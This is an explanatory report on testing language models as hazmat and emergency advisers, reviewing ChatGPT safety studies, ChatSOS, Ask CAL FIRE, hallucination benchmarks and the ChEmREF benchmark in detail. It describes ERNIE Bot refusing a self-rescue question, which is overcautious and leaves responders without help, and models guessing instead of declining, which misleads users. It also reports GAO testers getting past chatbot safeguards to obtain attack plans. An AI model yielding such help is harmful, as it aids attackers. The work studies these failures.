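The first Lake County call is the best case for using a model. The caller mentioned a strong smell and difficulty breathing, but the dispatch still went out as a vehicle fire. A model reading a live transcript could have flagged a possible chemical release and prompted the dispatcher to ask about the smell and the tanks. Karlsson and Gyllencreutz found that Swedish operators already listen for such words, so a simple checklist might work just as well. Real vehicle fires also smell and make people cough, so a model could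 raise false alarms. Before trusting it, a service would need to run it on recorded calls and count both the releases it caught and its false alarms.

The gap between the scene and the hospitals is harder to close with a model, because a model can only summarise what someone gives it, and people leave things out when they use chatbots too. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people using chatbots identified their health problem only about a third of the time, no better than people using search engines. The researchers attributed this partly to users not giving the chatbots all the relevant information. For the hospital, a model that replied first with the question "Are their clothes wet?" would have been more useful than one that answered at once.

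More advice would have done little for the Amarillo responders who put rescue first or had no equipment. It might have helped those who did not know they needed protection, if it had come over the radio before they went in. But Hall and colleagues point to studies of other workers in which training and education alone did not significantly improve the use of respiratory protection, while some efforts to change an organisation's attitude to safety did. A correct instruction on a screen seems closer to training.

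A model given the same incomplete description and US guideline as the poison centre could easily have given the same mistaken advice. One that retrieved the British guidance might have told staff to undress the patients first. Some chatbots refer such questions to experts, which is usually wise. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes an AI platform that sent a user to a poison centre, whose specialists took over within minutes. In Lake County, the same referral would have sent hospital staff back to the poison centre that had given them inadequate advice.

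### Comparing a model with the advice people actually get

Experts should therefore check both whether a model's advice is right and whether it is better than what responders would otherwise have had. Comparing the advice with an official text checks only whether it is right. If a model gives incomplete decontamination advice in one case out of ten, nobody can tell whether using it would make things worse without knowing how often a poison centre gives incomplete advice from the same poor description, even if one in ten sounds unacceptable.

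*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025) made this kind of comparison in medicine, using 50 real questions about radiation treatment for cancer. A reviewer rated 16% of the model's answers potentially harmful, compared with 13% of those from three clinical experts. The experts' individual rates were 8%, 14% and 16%, so the model did as badly as the worst of them. The difference between the model and the experts as a group was not statistically significant, but that is weak reassurance with so few questions. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in the model's favour to 15 against it.

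Results from one model or one type of poison may not apply to another. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared hospital records for poisoned patients. ChatGPT scored significantly lower than physicians on cases involving pesticides and biological toxins, while the Chinese model DeepSeek did about as well as the physicians. There were no significant differences for gas poisoning, mostly carbon monoxide, but there were few such cases.

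For hazmat, a fair test would give a model and an experienced poison specialist the same call, with the same facts missing and the same few minutes to respond. Both should be free to ask questions, since much of the harm in Lake County came from a question nobody asked. Experts would then mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Hiding the source is difficult, though. In the cancer study, physicians correctly identified the source of 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the clinicians'.

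Judging models against these two cases could set the human standard too low. Investigators went to Amarillo and Lake County because people had been hurt, so the cases cannot show how good poison centres and dispatchers usually are. A poison centre's mistake affects only the callers it serves, and the one involved here reviewed its guidelines afterwards, whereas a popular model could repeat one mistake in every county that used it. A fire department deciding whether to buy a model should also compare it with the remedies that investigators proposed for Lake County, such as training 911 operators to recognise a chemical release.

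## Chatbots as safety advisers: an expert review in 2023 and Cal Fire's assistant in 2025

Having specialists read a model's answers to some questions is quicker to arrange than comparing the model with an experienced poison specialist. Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues (2023) did this for *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice* in late January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT became public. They tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the findings describe an early chatbot and not what people use today.

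### Nine everyday safety questions

The team had 14 members and covered nine topics: using a phone while driving, keeping children safe around water, crowds at a street concert, falls among older people, exercising near traffic with asthma, asking a distressed colleague about suicidal thoughts, working under high pressure, sharing data with fitness apps, and operating heavy machinery while tired. None of the topics involved hazardous materials. Each specialist posed as a member of the public and asked whether something was safe, then how to do it more safely. They generally asked each question once, in a separate chat. The specialist then compared the answers with research and official guidance, described their strengths and weaknesses without scoring them, and consulted the others where necessary.

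Most of the advice agreed with the evidence in broad terms. ChatGPT correctly said that it is safe to ask a colleague about suicidal thoughts, although many people fear that asking will plant the idea. Most of the faults were in the details, and some of the worst were in the answers about crowds. ChatGPT defined a crowd crush well, but then advised people caught in one to stay upright, which they usually cannot control, and to keep moving forward, which no evidence supports. It recommended staying calm and also shouting or waving. It left out the advice to move somewhere safer while there is still room to walk.

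Small changes in wording changed ChatGPT's advice. It told a machine operator who typed "sleepy" to stop work and contact a supervisor. An operator who typed "tired" or "fatigued" got milder suggestions that didn't mention a supervisor. The answers averaged about seven recommendations, in no clear order of importance, and an operator short of sleep could have picked a rest break from the list and gone back to work just as sleepy. Some of the advice also suited only rich countries. ChatGPT recommended fences around swimming pools, but in poorer countries children mostly drown in open water near home. It cited no sources, and it warned users against relying on its advice only at login.

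Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues concluded that policymakers and risk managers should not use ChatGPT as a source of expert safety advice. That was reasonable for the chatbot they tested, but their method can't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. If changing one word in a question can change the answer, asking once reveals little about what the next user will get. The reviewers also knew the answers came from ChatGPT, and they did not compare them with those from a human adviser or a web search.

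The result also depends on who reviews the answers. The reviewers fault ChatGPT for recommending that people leave a building in stages and for advising against pushing at a bottleneck. Most of the research they cite against those answers is by Milad Haghani, one of the reviewers. Haghani may well be right, but another crowd specialist might have accepted both answers. Experts on chemical releases can also disagree, as PHMSA and Brown do over evacuation and sheltering.

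### A chatbot that declined to answer

Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues thought a chatbot that summarised traceable sources might be more useful than one that composed safety advice from memory. In *ChatSOS*, Tang, Chen and Chu (2024) built an assistant close to this. It searches 117 Chinese accident reports, mainly on explosions, for the ten passages closest to the user's question, then gives them to GPT-3.5 with the question. They compared ChatSOS with ordinary ChatGPT and with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

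Among other questions, Tang and colleagues asked how operators should rescue themselves in an explosion. ERNIE Bot declined to answer because the question "involves safety and rescue operations", and referred the user to the local emergency centre or fire department. They attribute the refusal to regulations, which they do not name, and did not score it.

ChatGPT gave twelve tips and scored 3.45 out of 5, partly because one tip, to avoid lifts, seemed irrelevant to the reviewers. ChatSOS scored 5. Its answer was better organised and mentioned protective equipment and the site's emergency procedures. But it left out ChatGPT's warnings to avoid flames, stay low in smoke and not go back inside. It also suggested that workers might shut down equipment or contain hazardous materials, which could keep them near a second explosion. The developers of ChatSOS awarded the 5 themselves, and it meant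 only that the answer was the best of the three, at about the level of a junior graduate student.

Their scoring also favoured guessing. ChatGPT got no score when it said it had no information about a 2022 warehouse explosion. ERNIE Bot got 3.70 for a summary of the same accident, although Tang and colleagues judged its explanation of the cause wrong. ChatGPT gave the wrong year and city for a 2015 explosion but still scored 3.25, because accuracy counted for only 30% of the total.

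### When declining helps

ERNIE Bot's referral would suit a bystander with a phone and time to use it. A worker in a damaged plant has to get out before calling anyone, and a chatbot can safely advise that worker to "get out and stay out." A referral to the fire department is useless to a firefighter.

Declining to answer protects the user when the model would otherwise have to guess and someone better informed can answer in time. For example, any specific evacuation distance for an unnamed gas in an unspecified container would be invented. But when an instruction is well established, applies in nearly every version of the situation, and is needed at once, declining withholds help. The first officers in Lake County needed to be told to stay out of the white cloud, and no expert had to work that out for them.

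Many questions contain both kinds of request, so refusing completely is often wrong even when part of the answer is unknown. A model can give the first safe step, ask for the missing fact and refer the user to someone who can answer the rest. It then has to make clear which part of the answer is settled, because a user may otherwise take a general warning to keep back to mean that they are already far enough away.

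ChatSOS, by contrast, declined because its developers had instructed it to use only the retrieved passages and to reply that it had insufficient information if they did not contain the answer. When they asked it to analyse the 2015 explosion, it gave the casualties but declined to give the cause. That is safer than inventing a cause, but the passage containing it may not have been retrieved. In three trial searches with accident questions, the first ten passages included 67% to 86% of the relevant passages found in the first fifty. A user who reads "insufficient information" can't tell whether the answer is unknown or the search missed it.

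### Misuse and restrictions on chemical answers

Developers also make chatbots decline questions whose answers could help someone cause harm. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, all four produced feasible information for an attack. Two did so for attacks involving explosives and two for attacks involving the electrical grid. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, but GAO got past them with common techniques.

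None of the four attack plans involved releasing a toxic chemical, so the tests are only indirectly relevant to hazmat advice. They support restricting help with planning an attack, because speed alone can help an attacker. They also show that a refusal may not stop someone who keeps trying. A responder with a leaking tank is more likely than an attacker to give up after the first refusal, so a poorly targeted restriction could hinder honest users more than attackers. GAO did not measure how many real attackers the safeguards deter, and that number could be large.

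Most of these precautions are already public. PHMSA has given away millions of copies of the Guidebook, so a chatbot that refuses to state chlorine's isolation distance keeps very little from an attacker. An attacker could use warnings about what makes a release worse, such as wetting certain pesticides, as instructions, but responders need those warnings and product labels often carry them too. Blocking every question that names a dangerous chemical would deny responders advice on the substances for which they need it most. It would be better to restrict requests for help making, obtaining or spreading a substance, although people can lie about their purpose. A fire department testing a model should therefore include the most toxic substances it might meet and count unhelpful refusals as well as wrong answers.

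### Ask CAL FIRE

In May 2025, the California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, put a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE on its website. Users could ask about protecting a home, preparing for a fire, or the latest on any wildfire over ten acres. Governor Gavin Newsom promised "real-time information" in the California Governor's Office announcement, *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). According to the same announcement, the answers came from information already on Cal Fire's website, so they could be no more current than those pages.

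Reporters at CalMatters, a California news organisation, tried Cal Fire's chatbot in May and June and published the results on 9 July in *Cal Fire Rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025). Citibot, a South Carolina company that sells such tools to local governments, supplied the chatbot, which drew on Cal Fire's main website and its preparedness site. The table lists the questions CalMatters described.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | What CalMatters found |
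|---|---|---|
| Which fires are active? | A list of current fires | Accurate |
| What should be in an evacuation kit? | A specific list | The only wording that produced a list |
| The same, but for a "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" | A link to the preparedness site, sometimes with "I'm not sure" | Two of these terms appear on that site |
| Is the Ranch Fire contained? | 50% contained as of 10 June | Six days out of date; the fire was 85% contained |
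| Are there job openings at Cal Fire? | None | The state's job site listed two |
| Are there evacuation orders for a fire? | No information | The chatbot could not provide this |
| Who issues evacuation orders? | Sometimes law enforcement, sometimes that it did not know | Law enforcement is correct |
| What can you help me with? | No answer in early May | By mid-June it listed its topics |

CalMatters wrote that none of the answers was incorrect and treated the outdated ones as a separate problem. That seems generous, since the chatbot had falsely told a user there were no jobs. The Ranch Fire answer at least included its date, and it erred on the side of caution because the fire was better contained than the chatbot stated. With a fast-spreading fire, a six-day-old figure could have made people feel safe when they were not.

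The evacuation-kit answers had the same fault as ChatGPT's advice to tired machine operators two years earlier. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, told CalMatters that people facing a fire need accurate and consistent answers and will not stop to think about the best way to ask. A department can easily check for this fault by asking each important question in several wordings and comparing the answers.

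Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy communications chief, told CalMatters that he and a team of about four had tested the chatbot before launch with questions they expected from the public. Staff were now reading users' questions and improving the answers, and Sanchez asked people to be patient. The repaired answer to "What can you help me with?" shows that such fixes could work, but people had already been using the chatbot for weeks at the start of the fire season. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said agencies should set performance criteria before they choose a vendor, ideally with an independent body writing the tests. Gascó-Hernandez added that members of the public should try a chatbot before launch, and in Cal Fire's case such testers might well have typed "go bag".

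Sanchez agreed that people could reasonably expect answers about evacuations. He suggested that for a fire with no evacuation orders, the chatbot should reply that there don't appear to be any evacuations. That answer would be safe only if the chatbot had a complete and current record of the orders. Without one, it would be treating missing data as evidence that there were no orders, and "I don't know, check with the sheriff" would be a better answer.

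R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that the agency should not have started with a chatbot. The think tank would instead have used automatic feeds for containment figures, connections to the counties' evacuation data, and a fixed page of approved answers about supplies. The fixed page makes sense because everyone should get the same list. The feeds would have helped too, but a chatbot could also read from them, so they are more a reason for better data than a reason against chatbots. R Street Institute also blames Newsom's 2023 order encouraging agencies to try generative AI, but Cal Fire told CalMatters that the chatbot was independent of that order.

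Cal Fire still offers the chatbot. In a social media post online by August 2026, the agency recommended it for preparedness and active incidents but directed people to their county sheriff, local emergency office and other official safety agencies for evacuation orders. This limit is sensible, and narrower than Sanchez had hoped. The agency did not say in the post whether the chatbot's other answers had improved.

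### How often current models guess

Ask CAL FIRE often failed by not answering. Some of the most capable models now tend instead to give a wrong answer when they do not know the right one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with factual questions. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When Artificial Analysis launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, according to its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

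Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore excludes every question the model gets right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon on its high setting share the lowest rate on the page, 4%.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right, not among all questions. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and has a rate of 50% gives 15 wrong answers. A model that gets only 30 right and has a rate of 10% gives 7 wrong answers but leaves 63 questions without a full answer. The second model misleads people less often but also helps them far less. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current results page, at 8%.

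Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, so even the top-scoring model gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the questions it does not get right.

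These general factual questions test what a model can recall. They do not measure how well it handles hazmat, which researchers test separately with tools such as ChEmREF. A model given the right page of the Guidebook might guess much less, or it might fill in a missing container or wind speed without mentioning it. An examiner could check by including questions that have no answer, such as one about an unassigned UN number, and counting how often the model gives a distance anyway.

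## ChEmREF: testing model advice against the Guidebook

In November 2025, three computer scientists at the University of Southern California published *ChEmREF*, a test of how well language models know what the Guidebook tells responders to do (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025). They asked six models to identify hazardous chemicals, recommend precautions and answer exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best results, with 68.0% on everyday chemical names, 52.7% on precautions and 63.9% on the exams. The researchers concluded that models could help responders but need careful human oversight. That conclusion is sensible, but several of the scores mean less than they appear to, and two of the published examples of advice contradict the Guidebook.

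### Three tasks and six models

The first task is to translate between ways of writing a chemical's name. Surana and colleagues took 1,035 chemicals from the 2024 Guidebook and looked up their other names in PubChem, a public chemical database. The solvent tert-butyl alcohol, for example, has the UN number 1120 and synonyms such as trimethylcarbinol. Its four systematic forms are its systematic name, its molecular formula (C₄H₁₀O), and its SMILES and InChI strings, which each describe the molecule's structure as a line of characters. For 100 chemicals chosen at random, the models made 19 kinds of translation, 12 among the four systematic forms and seven to or from the common name. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly.

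The second task asks for advice about 100 chemicals under six headings: fire or explosion, health, public safety, protective clothing, spill or leak, and first aid. The questions named each chemical in all four systematic forms, one per question, so each model answered 2,400 questions (100 × 4 × 6). A model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, compared each answer with the Guidebook's text and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Surana and colleagues also used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, and a formula for errors in numbers.

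The third task consists of 865 multiple-choice questions from 46 quizzes on ProProfs, a quiz website.

Besides GPT-4o, ChEmREF tested Meta's Llama-3.1, Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3 and Phi-4, the chemistry model ChemLLM and the medical model Med42. All six date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations. The tested models answered from memory, without access to the Guidebook.

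| Model | Systematic forms | Everyday names | Advice (model judge) | Average error in numbers | Exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 68.0% | 52.7% | 2.0 | 63.9% |
| Med42 | 88.7% | 61.9% | 50.8% | 3.7 | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 93.1% | 67.3% | 50.7% | 5.1 | 60.0% |
| ChemLLM | 79.9% | 56.8% | 46.3% | 120.0 | 47.3% |
| Phi-3 | 93.7% | 60.0% | 42.7% | 3.8 | 49.0% |
| Phi-4 | 97.2% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 2.8 | 60.0% |

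ChemLLM came last on the systematic forms and on the exams, even though it had been trained on 7 million chemistry questions and answers. Surana and colleagues suggest that specialising a model can make it lose general knowledge that is useful in emergency response, which draws on many fields.

ChEmREF also ranks the models by an overall average, which is a poor guide for choosing a model to give advice because it includes BERTScore and leaves out the errors in numbers. Phi-4 has a higher average than Phi-3, although Phi-4's advice score is 17 points lower. BERTScore is nearly the same for Phi-4 (79.9) and GPT-4o (80.2), while the model judge gives GPT-4o twice as many marks. One likely reason is that an instruction and its opposite can use almost the same words.

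### Chemical names with more than one right answer

Responders read a UN number off a placard or hear a name over the radio. They have no reason to use SMILES, so everyday names matter more to them than systematic forms. The six models averaged only 60.5% on everyday names, compared with about 91% on systematic forms. Part of the gap may come from the prompts. For the systematic forms, Surana and colleagues showed the models a worked example and asked them to reason step by step. They did neither for everyday names, because a pilot study had found no consistent benefit.

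Most models struggled to give a chemical's UN number. A developer can easily avoid this weakness by using an ordinary database to look up the number.

Some of the questions have several right answers. One sample question asks for the SMILES form of C₄H₁₀O, and the answer key gives tert-butyl alcohol. Seven compounds have that formula, including diethyl ether, which is much more flammable. Surana and colleagues introduce the task with the example of converting C₂H₆O to "ethanol", but dimethyl ether, a flammable gas, has the same formula. A model that asked which compound the user meant would score zero, even though that would be the right reply at a real incident.

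The UN numbers cause a similar problem. In the Guidebook's index, PHMSA lists 1120 as "Butanols", a group of related alcohols, and gives isobutanol a separate number, 1212. A model that answered "butanols" for 1120 would match the Guidebook but get no credit, because the answer key has "tert-butyl alcohol". Even in SMILES, the same molecule can be written in more than one way. OC(C)(C)C describes the same molecule as the key's CC(C)(C)O, but Surana and colleagues acknowledge that only PubChem's version is scored as correct.

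The scoring of the first task therefore counts some correct answers as errors and some lucky guesses as correct. The ambiguity also affects the advice task, where a quarter of the questions identify the chemical only by its formula. A model could give perfect advice for dimethyl ether and fail because the expected answer was for ethanol. Using the names and numbers that responders see would have made that task fairer and more realistic.

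### What 52.7% on advice means

GPT-4o's advice score of 52.7% is an average of zeros, halves and ones, so readers can't tell from it how many answers were wrong. A model could get that score with about 5% of its answers fully correct and the rest partly correct, or with about 53% fully correct and the rest wrong. A crew with the book at hand might be able to fill the gaps in the first model's advice, but the second model would mislead them nearly half the time. Surana and colleagues think the errors are mostly of the milder kind, such as recommending protective equipment without mentioning gloves or eye protection, but they report only the average, which fits either case.

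The top mark is also easier to earn than it sounds, because the judge's instructions allow it for an answer that contains "most or all" of the important details. The judge decides how much a missing detail matters.

The judge scores a model against an approved reference answer taken from the Guidebook, so a firefighter who read the right page aloud would score 100%. The benchmark can therefore show that a model falls short of the book, but not that it improves on it. The argument for using a model is speed, but Surana and colleagues did not measure how long a responder takes with the book or with a model.

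Some questions also leave out facts that a responder would need to use the Guidebook. One sample question, about evacuation steps for a chlorine leak near a populated area, omits the container, time of day and wind, and the Guidebook's distances for chlorine depend on all three. The first step in the sample recommendation is to park emergency vehicles 300 feet from the edge of the spill. If the leak came from a rail car in a light wind, the vehicles would be well inside the 3,000-foot isolation zone.

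The effective sample is also smaller than 2,400 questions. The Guidebook has only about sixty orange guides, so with six headings there are at most about 360 different reference texts, and each chemical appears in four forms. GPT-4o, Med42 and Llama-3.1 score within two percentage points of one another on advice, too close to rank them with confidence.

### The sodium superoxide answer

Surana and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's answers in full. The question was about a fire involving sodium superoxide, an oxidiser (a substance that can make other materials burn more fiercely). The judge scored the answer 0.5 because it left out two hazards listed in the Guidebook: containers may explode when heated, and runoff may create a fire or explosion hazard.

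Either omission could get someone hurt. Without the warnings, a crew may work too close to containers that could explode, or let the runoff drain towards something that burns. To catch an omission, a reader needs a list of what the answer must contain, and a reader who already has that list needs the model less.

The answer is long and orderly, which makes it look complete, so a hurried reader may overlook the omissions. It has more than 300 words in nine numbered points, and the evacuation distance comes after more than 200 words. One point recommends clear and constant communication, which applies to any fire.

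Surana and colleagues read 20 of GPT-4o's answers and found that many went beyond the question, which they warn could slow responders down. Their scoring does not discourage this, because they instruct the judge to accept extra material as long as it is accurate. Their questions may also have prompted some of the extra material. Their sample fire question, about a different chemical, asks for fire control, explosion risks and evacuation procedures, and the sodium superoxide answer has exactly those three headings. A stricter test could limit answers to 60 words, or count only the precautions in the first few lines.

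The judge also missed that GPT-4o's advice not to use water on the fire directly conflicts with the Guidebook. ERG's *Guide 143* (2024), which covers unstable oxidisers, calls for water on a small fire and for flooding a large one from a distance. PHMSA lists the closely related potassium superoxide under Guide 143, and sodium superoxide almost certainly belongs there too. The guide also includes both hazards that the judge found missing.

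GPT-4o's advice has some basis in chemistry, since superoxides react with water and release oxygen. The guide also warns of a violent reaction if water gets inside a container. Experts could reasonably disagree about which instruction is safer, but the benchmark treats the Guidebook as correct, so an answer that forbids the Guidebook's first choice should have lost marks. Instead, the judge's summary describes the answer as accurate and favorably mentions its coverage of extinguishing agents.

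The reference text is probably the reason. For the fire category, Surana and colleagues told the judge to look at flammability, reactivity and explosiveness, which are on a guide's hazard page. The firefighting instructions are on the response page, and none of the other five categories covers them. If the reference text left out the line about water, the judge had nothing to compare GPT-4o's instruction with. In that case, the benchmark did not check the models' firefighting advice for any of the 100 chemicals, even though what not to put on a fire is among the first things a crew needs to know.

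Another of Surana and colleagues' examples has a similar fault. Its expected answer for a fire involving mercuric nitrate recommends dry chemical powder or carbon dioxide. PHMSA's index lists mercuric nitrate under Guide 141. According to ERG's *Guide 141* (2020), crews should use water on a small fire and should not use dry chemicals, and carbon dioxide may give limited control. This example may not have affected any scores, because the judge worked from the Guidebook's text. Still, three researchers, one with hazmat training, published it as a model answer, which shows how easily people can miss a plausible mistake when they don't check each line against the source.

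A small error in a chemical's name can reverse the correct advice. CAMEO Chemicals' *Chemical Datasheet* for sodium peroxide lists it under Guide 144, which covers oxidisers that react with water and forbids water and foam. A dispatcher who mishears "superoxide" as "peroxide", or a model that confuses the two, could therefore give a crew the wrong instruction.

### Missing numbers and a formula that rewards zero

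When the Guidebook's text contained a number, the models gave the same kind of number, such as a length for a length, only 20% of the time. This is the benchmark's most useful result because it does not depend on a judge's opinion. Without a distance, an instruction to evacuate the area is of little use to a police officer who has to decide where to put the roadblock. The sample questions do not explicitly ask for numbers, so the models might have given more of them if asked directly.

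For the answers that did include a suitable number, Surana and colleagues calculated the average relative error:

error = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the Guidebook's number for question i, ŷᵢ is the model's number, and n is the number of answers counted. Suppose the Guidebook's distance is 330 feet. A model that answers 990 feet is off by 660 feet and scores 660 / 330 = 2.0. A model that answers 0 feet is off by 330 feet and scores 1.0. Lower scores are better, so the 0-foot answer ranks higher even though it would leave people standing next to the leak.

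| Model's answer | Error score when the Guidebook has 330 feet |
|---|---|
| 0 feet | 1.0 |
| 165 feet | 0.5 |
| 330 feet | 0 |
| 495 feet | 0.5 |
| 660 feet | 1.0 |
| 990 feet | 2.0 |
| 3,300 feet | 9.0 |
| No distance | Not counted |

The error for an underestimated distance can't exceed 1.0, but the error for an overestimate has no limit. GPT-4o had the lowest average error of the six models, at 2.0. A program that answered "0" to every question would have scored 1.0, lower than any of the models. A model can also keep its average error down by giving no number, which the models did most of the time.

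GPT-4o's answer on sodium superoxide shows the same bias with real distances. It recommended evacuating at least 150 metres. Guide 143 sets 25 metres for a spill of a solid and 800 metres for a fire involving a tank or rail car. The answer's error is 5.0 measured against 25 metres but only 0.81 measured against 800 metres, even though in a fire it could leave people at less than a fifth of the guide's distance from a tank that might explode.

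An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. Ten answers that are each three times too long average 2.0, and so do nine perfect answers and one that is 21 times too long. If every answer were equally wrong, ChemLLM's average of 120 would mean answering more than seven miles instead of 330 feet, but a few absurd answers could produce the same average. Surana and colleagues checked some of the answers by hand and found that ChemLLM tended to overestimate. They call the measure "cautiousness" and describe ChemLLM as the most cautious model, although the formula ignores the direction of an error.

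It would be more informative to report separately how often the model gave no number, how often its number was too low, and how often it was too high. If a single score is necessary, one option is the absolute value of ln(ŷ / y), which is 1.1 for a distance that is either three times too long or three times too short, and infinite for an answer of 0 feet. A fire department might want to penalize distances that are too short more heavily than those that are too long.

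The reference numbers need checking as well. Surana and colleagues use 330 feet as an example of a safe evacuation distance for an ammonia leak. This is probably a general figure from the orange guide rather than one from the tables that apply to ammonia. If a model gave about 500 feet, the tables' isolation distance for a highway tanker, its error against that reference would be about 0.5.

### One expert's check of the judge

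Surana and colleagues also compared the model judge with an emergency medical technician (EMT) who had hazmat training and five years of field experience. The two separately scored answers from three models using the same rules.

| Model | Agreement between judge and EMT | Judge's average score | EMT's average score | Judge's score in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 88.5% | 69.8% | 62.0% | 50.7% |
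| Phi-4 | 94.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 52.7% |

The ChEmREF paper describes the sample as 96 responses, but its percentages fit 96 responses from each of the three models, or 288 in all. The reported 88.5%, 94.8% and 76.0% correspond to 85, 91 and 73 out of 96, and they could not come from 32 responses per model.

The judge and the EMT gave GPT-4o almost identical average marks, but they marked 23 of its 96 answers differently. By the EMT's standard, the judge must have been too generous with some answers and too strict with others, so that the differences cancelled out. A judge like this may be good enough to compare models over hundreds of answers, but it is not good enough to decide whether a particular precaution is safe to send to a crew.

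High agreement is also easier to reach when nearly all the answers get the same mark. If the judge and the EMT had assigned only top and bottom marks, at random, in the proportions that produce Phi-4's averages, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time. The 94.8% is better than that, but the comparison makes it less impressive.

Phi-4's scores are the most puzzling part of the check. Its advice scored by far the lowest in the main results, at 25.2%, but the highest in this sample, at about 85% from both graders. Chance cannot explain a gap of 60 points in a sample of 96. The graders may have seen answers from a different run, the main run may have contained many blank or badly formatted answers, or someone may have mislabelled a file. Surana and colleagues offer no explanation. All three models scored higher in the sample than in the main results, so the sample does not seem to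 represent the 2,400 questions. Until someone explains the gap, a department choosing a small model to run on its own computers cannot tell whether Phi-4 is the best or the worst of the three.

It is also unclear which model judged the answers, because Surana and colleagues name GPT-4-Turbo in the main text and GPT-4o in the appendix. If the judge was GPT-4o, it marked its own answers, and a slight preference for its own style could explain its 1.9-point lead over Med42. They acknowledge that using a related model as judge could introduce bias, and offer the EMT's review as a safeguard.

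The EMT appears to be one of the three authors, who say that one of them has the same qualifications. An author can grade competently but knows what the team hopes to find. With one grader, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors and how much from ordinary variation between experts. An EMT's experience is also closer to first aid than to choosing an extinguishing agent. Two or three graders from outside the team, including a hazmat technician, would have made the check far more convincing. Surana and colleagues call a larger human study a critical next step.

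### An exam question with no right answer

GPT-4o scored 63.9% on the exams, getting about 310 of the 865 questions wrong. The models' average score ranged from 75.6% on workplace safety and hazard communication to 46.5% on chemical safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They averaged 51.9% on hazmat awareness and operations, the category closest to a first responder's basic training. Some categories contain very little material, and all the transport safety questions come from a single quiz.

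Surana and colleagues report a mean of 62.0% for the six models across all the exams, but the six scores in the main results average 56.4%. The higher figure is consistent with averaging by quiz, which gives a quiz of ten questions the same weight as one of fifty.

The ChEmREF researchers say the questions come from real certification exams and that educators and learners had reviewed the answers on the website. They also filtered and verified the questions themselves. But the answer key is wrong for one of the two sample questions they published. The question asks when a driver carrying hazardous materials must check the tyres, and the key gives every 150 miles or every three hours, whichever comes first. The federal rule, 49 CFR 397.17, as published by FindLaw, requires a check at the beginning of each trip and each time the driver parks. None of the four options matches this. The closest,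 "only at the start of the trip", excludes the checks when the driver parks.

The answer key may confuse the rule for tyres with the rule for cargo. J. J. Keller's *Vehicle Inspection & Maintenance FAQs* gives three hours or 150 miles as part of the rule for checking that a load is secure. Federal rules once required regular stops to check tyres, because overheated tyres can catch fire. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the regulator dropped these stops because better tyres had made such fires much rarer and because frequent, predictable stops by hazmat lorries were a security risk. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) already has the current wording, so the change is not recent.

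There may be more bad questions among the 865, because this was one of only two that Surana and colleagues chose to print, after checking the set. One alone would make little difference to a score. A model can get the mark here only by choosing an answer that is legally wrong, as it might if it had learned the same mistake from study websites. Finding out how common such questions are would require checking a random sample, which a hazmat instructor could do in a day or two. The other printed question is about how much chlorine a lorry must carry before its driver has to stop at railway crossings. Both concern the rules for drivers, which a firefighter at a leak rarely needs.

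To check whether the models might have seen the questions in training, Surana and colleagues searched four large public collections of training text and found no exact copies. The search could not cover GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI has not published, and it would have missed reworded versions.

In the notes to their public code, Surana and colleagues describe the exam as "617+" questions instead of 865. The notes also list a version of Med42 built on Llama 3, whereas the paper describes one built on Llama 2. Anyone who wants to repeat the test would first have to find out which questions and which model produced the published scores.

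### Testing newer models

Current models are much stronger than these six and would very probably score higher on all three tasks. Letting a model search the Guidebook should help even more with the advice task, and Surana and colleagues recommend trying it. The 52.7% measures what an older model could remember, so it is not a good estimate of how a current product would perform.

Later chemistry benchmarks do not fill this gap, because they test other skills. *ChemEval* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses models on chemistry in general, and *ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues) tests whether models can plan the steps of a laboratory synthesis. *ChemReason-Bench* requires answers in a fixed format, so a program can check each step against the conditions of the experiment. A hazmat test could do the same, with separate fields for the container, the distance, the unit and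 the extinguishing agent. A program would then spot a missing distance or a ban on water without a judge.

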